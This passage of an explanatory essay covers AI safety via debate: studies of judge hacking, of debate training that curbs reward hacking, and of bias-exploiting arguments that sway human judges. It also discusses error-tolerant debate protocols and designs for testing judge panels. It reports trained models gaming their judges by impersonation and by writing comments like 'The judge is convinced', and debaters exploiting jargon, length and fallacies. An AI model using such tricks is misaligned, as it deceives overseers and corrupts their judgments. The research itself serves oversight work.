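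The training method may explain part of the stagnation. When Wang rewarded the smallest model for correct answers instead, its accuracy still did not rise detectably, but it didn't collapse, and a larger model improved by about 5 points. Judges of similar size from different companies differed widely in how badly the trained model fooled them, so a developer can't tell from size alone how well a panel member will resist being fooled.

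Wang's experiment had no opponent to criticize the answers. In debate, an opponent is supposed to protect against judge hacking, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested whether it does, again on mathematics and with an AI judge. Models trained without an opponent learned tricks such as impersonation and writing comments like "The judge is convinced". Training with an opponent reduced this kind of cheating.

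The researchers also deliberately weakened the judge. With only a single reply from the opponent, the weakened judge was much less reliable than the normal one, and the opponent could easily sway it. Allowing the original debater a rebuttal raised the weakened judge's accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge without a rebuttal. A longer exchange can thus make up for some of a judge's weakness, but the judge's verdicts still got worse during training at a similar rate in both cases. These results concern questions with provable answers, where an opponent can point to the faulty line. The opponent's job is harder when a debater tries to mislead the judge by appealing to its values.

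### Tricks that work on both groups

An experiment with human judges suggests that some weaknesses have little to do with group membership. In a preregistered study, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias by making the speeches longer, filling them with professional jargon, adding logical fallacies, or returning to facts the side had introduced at the start. They rewrote the right side's arguments as often as the wrong side's.

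The rewriting moved votes towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The debater who spoke first won 67% of the votes when it had the rewritten speeches and 50% when its opponent did. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant separately, so the study is better evidence for a general effect than for any particular trick. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which a judge could properly have counted in their favour.

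The effect may be smaller in a real debate. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. They also left the other debater's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not object to a fallacy or explain the jargon. Such objections might have weakened the effect, since judges who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But some of them may have noticed the manipulation because they already disagreed with that side, and only 30% of judges identified it.

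But a trained debater might find better tricks than these and combine several of them. Liu and colleagues told their models which tricks to use and did not study whether models would discover them through training.

They also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This looks like a bias towards the first speaker, who won about 60% of the votes whichever side was right. But the debates covered only four stories, and the speaking order never changed within a story, so the first speaker may have had the stronger case in some of them. A developer could easily check this by running each debate in both orders.

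The study did not record the judges' politics, so it can't show directly how a politically balanced panel would behave. But there is no obvious reason why a liking for jargon or long speeches should differ by party, and if it doesn't, balancing the panel will not help. Suppose a trick raises each judge's chance of voting yes from 50% to 58.6%, in both group A and group B. A majority of three independent judges will then vote yes 63% of the time, and a majority of nine 70% of the time, regardless of how many come from each group. If the trick instead raised the chance by 8.6 points in group A and lowered it by 8.6 points in group B, the effects would cancel if the groups had equal weight.

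Replacing judges would not reveal the shared bias either, since the composition effect could be zero. To detect it, the developer would need debates with known answers, or pairs of debates that differ only in style. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues similarly list biased judgment and contested values as separate obstacles to human supervision of AI.

Konstantinos Voudouris also wrote *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (June 2026), with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. Liu and colleagues cite it among work on the benefits and vulnerabilities of deciding by jury. By the logic of Condorcet's theorem, a jury helps only against tricks that fool fewer than half the judges. If judges fall for a trick independently, one that fools 20% of them wins over a majority of five only 6% of the time, but one that fools 60% does so 68% of the time. A jury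 therefore protects against unusual weaknesses but makes common ones easier to exploit, and training will push debaters towards the common ones.

Other remedies change how people judge instead of who judges. Among the 242 judges in the detective study who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This doesn't show that telling judges to look for such evidence would work, but a developer could test the instruction on half her panels. Liu and colleagues also suggest checklists that make judges consider evidence, logic and replies to objections before voting.

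### Can debate tolerate some wrong judgments?

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues outline assumes good human input. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) asks whether debate could work if the input is merely good enough. His version breaks a large question into many small ones for people to answer. He assumes that people answer at most a small fraction *ε* (epsilon) of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

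One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may reject the human answers to up to a fraction *ε* of all questions and replace them with any answers he likes. If Alice's case depends on one human answer, Bob can reject that answer and win. Alice still wins if she has more independent lines of argument than Bob can defeat within his limit. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any errors within that limit. The rule is deliberately harsh on her because the errors might be in the worst possible places.

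Irving himself points out a difficulty with the phrase "all questions". People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer towards unusual ones. If half the questions in their debates come from that 1%, the human answers will be wrong half the time. A developer can observe which questions trained debaters end up asking, but would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly. For example, a judge who is reliable on almost everything may be unreliable on the few facts tied to her group identity, and a debater has a strong incentive to steer the debate towards those facts.

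The AI researcher Wei Dai objected that no experiment can verify *ε* for questions whose answers are unknown. He also doubted that many arguments would survive the rule, because the questions relevant to any one claim are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to reject every human answer that matters. Irving replied that *ε* could be estimated by giving some questions to larger or more expert teams with more time. As a fallback, he suggested that a developer could raise *ε* until the system stopped making useful progress, then reduce it slightly, though he admitted this "isn't amazing". He did not answer the second objection.

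Comparing opposed groups of judges gives a partial check on *ε* without an answer key. Suppose A and B judges give different answers to 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions that each have a right answer. Exactly one group is wrong on each question where they differ, so at least one group is wrong on 10% or more of the whole set. The comparison can show that an assumed *ε* of 1% is too low for at least one group, but it can't show that any figure is high enough, because both groups may share an error.

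When the small questions are themselves matters of judgment, it is less clear whether "error" means anything. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that current protocols assume one person can judge each part of a task clearly and correctly, but that experts will still disagree on some parts. Breaking up the question is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. For the handgun ban, the crime figures are probably easier to judge than the whole question, but the choice between safety and liberty probably is not.

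### Testing a panel design against trained debaters

A developer can test her panel before relying on it by sending the same debates to panels with a majority from group A, balanced panels and panels with a majority from group B. Panels of four could have three A judges and one B judge, two of each, or one A judge and three B judges, with a coin toss for ties. She records whether each verdict favours the side that A prefers. Counting only yes verdicts could hide the effect of panel composition, because claims that A likes and claims that B likes could cancel out.

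To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 50% rate and a 60% rate, she needs about 385 panels of each kind at the usual 5% significance level. With three kinds of panel and four judges on each, that is 4,620 votes. Using 385 different debates, each judged once by every kind of panel, is better than sending a few debates to hundreds of panels, because the effect may vary between debates. It also lets her compare different panels' verdicts on the same debate. If two kinds of panel disagree on only 30% of debates, about 230 debates would be enough to detect a 10-point difference.

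She then repeats the test with debaters optimized to win before that design. Full training takes a lot of compute, but she can approximate it with less by using best-of-*N*, in which a debater writes several versions of each speech and uses the one most likely to win. According to *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, choosing among ten versions was enough to produce judge hacking in some cases, though its effects may differ from those of full training. Best-of-*N* also lets her optimize one debater at a time. If she optimized both equally, their tricks might cancel out, leaving the verdicts unchanged while the arguments got worse.

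The second stage needs more panels. To detect that optimization has widened the gap between A-majority and B-majority panels by 10 points, she has to compare four percentages instead of two, which takes nearly 800 panels for each percentage. She should also use new judges from the same pool, to tell whether the debater has learned the group's weaknesses or only the habits of a few individuals.

If the gap widens, the debaters have probably learned appeals that suit one group. If it stays the same, they may still have learned tricks that work on everyone, so some debates should have known answers to test for this. A debater assigned the wrong answer in those debates should not win more often after optimization than before, whichever kind of panel is judging.
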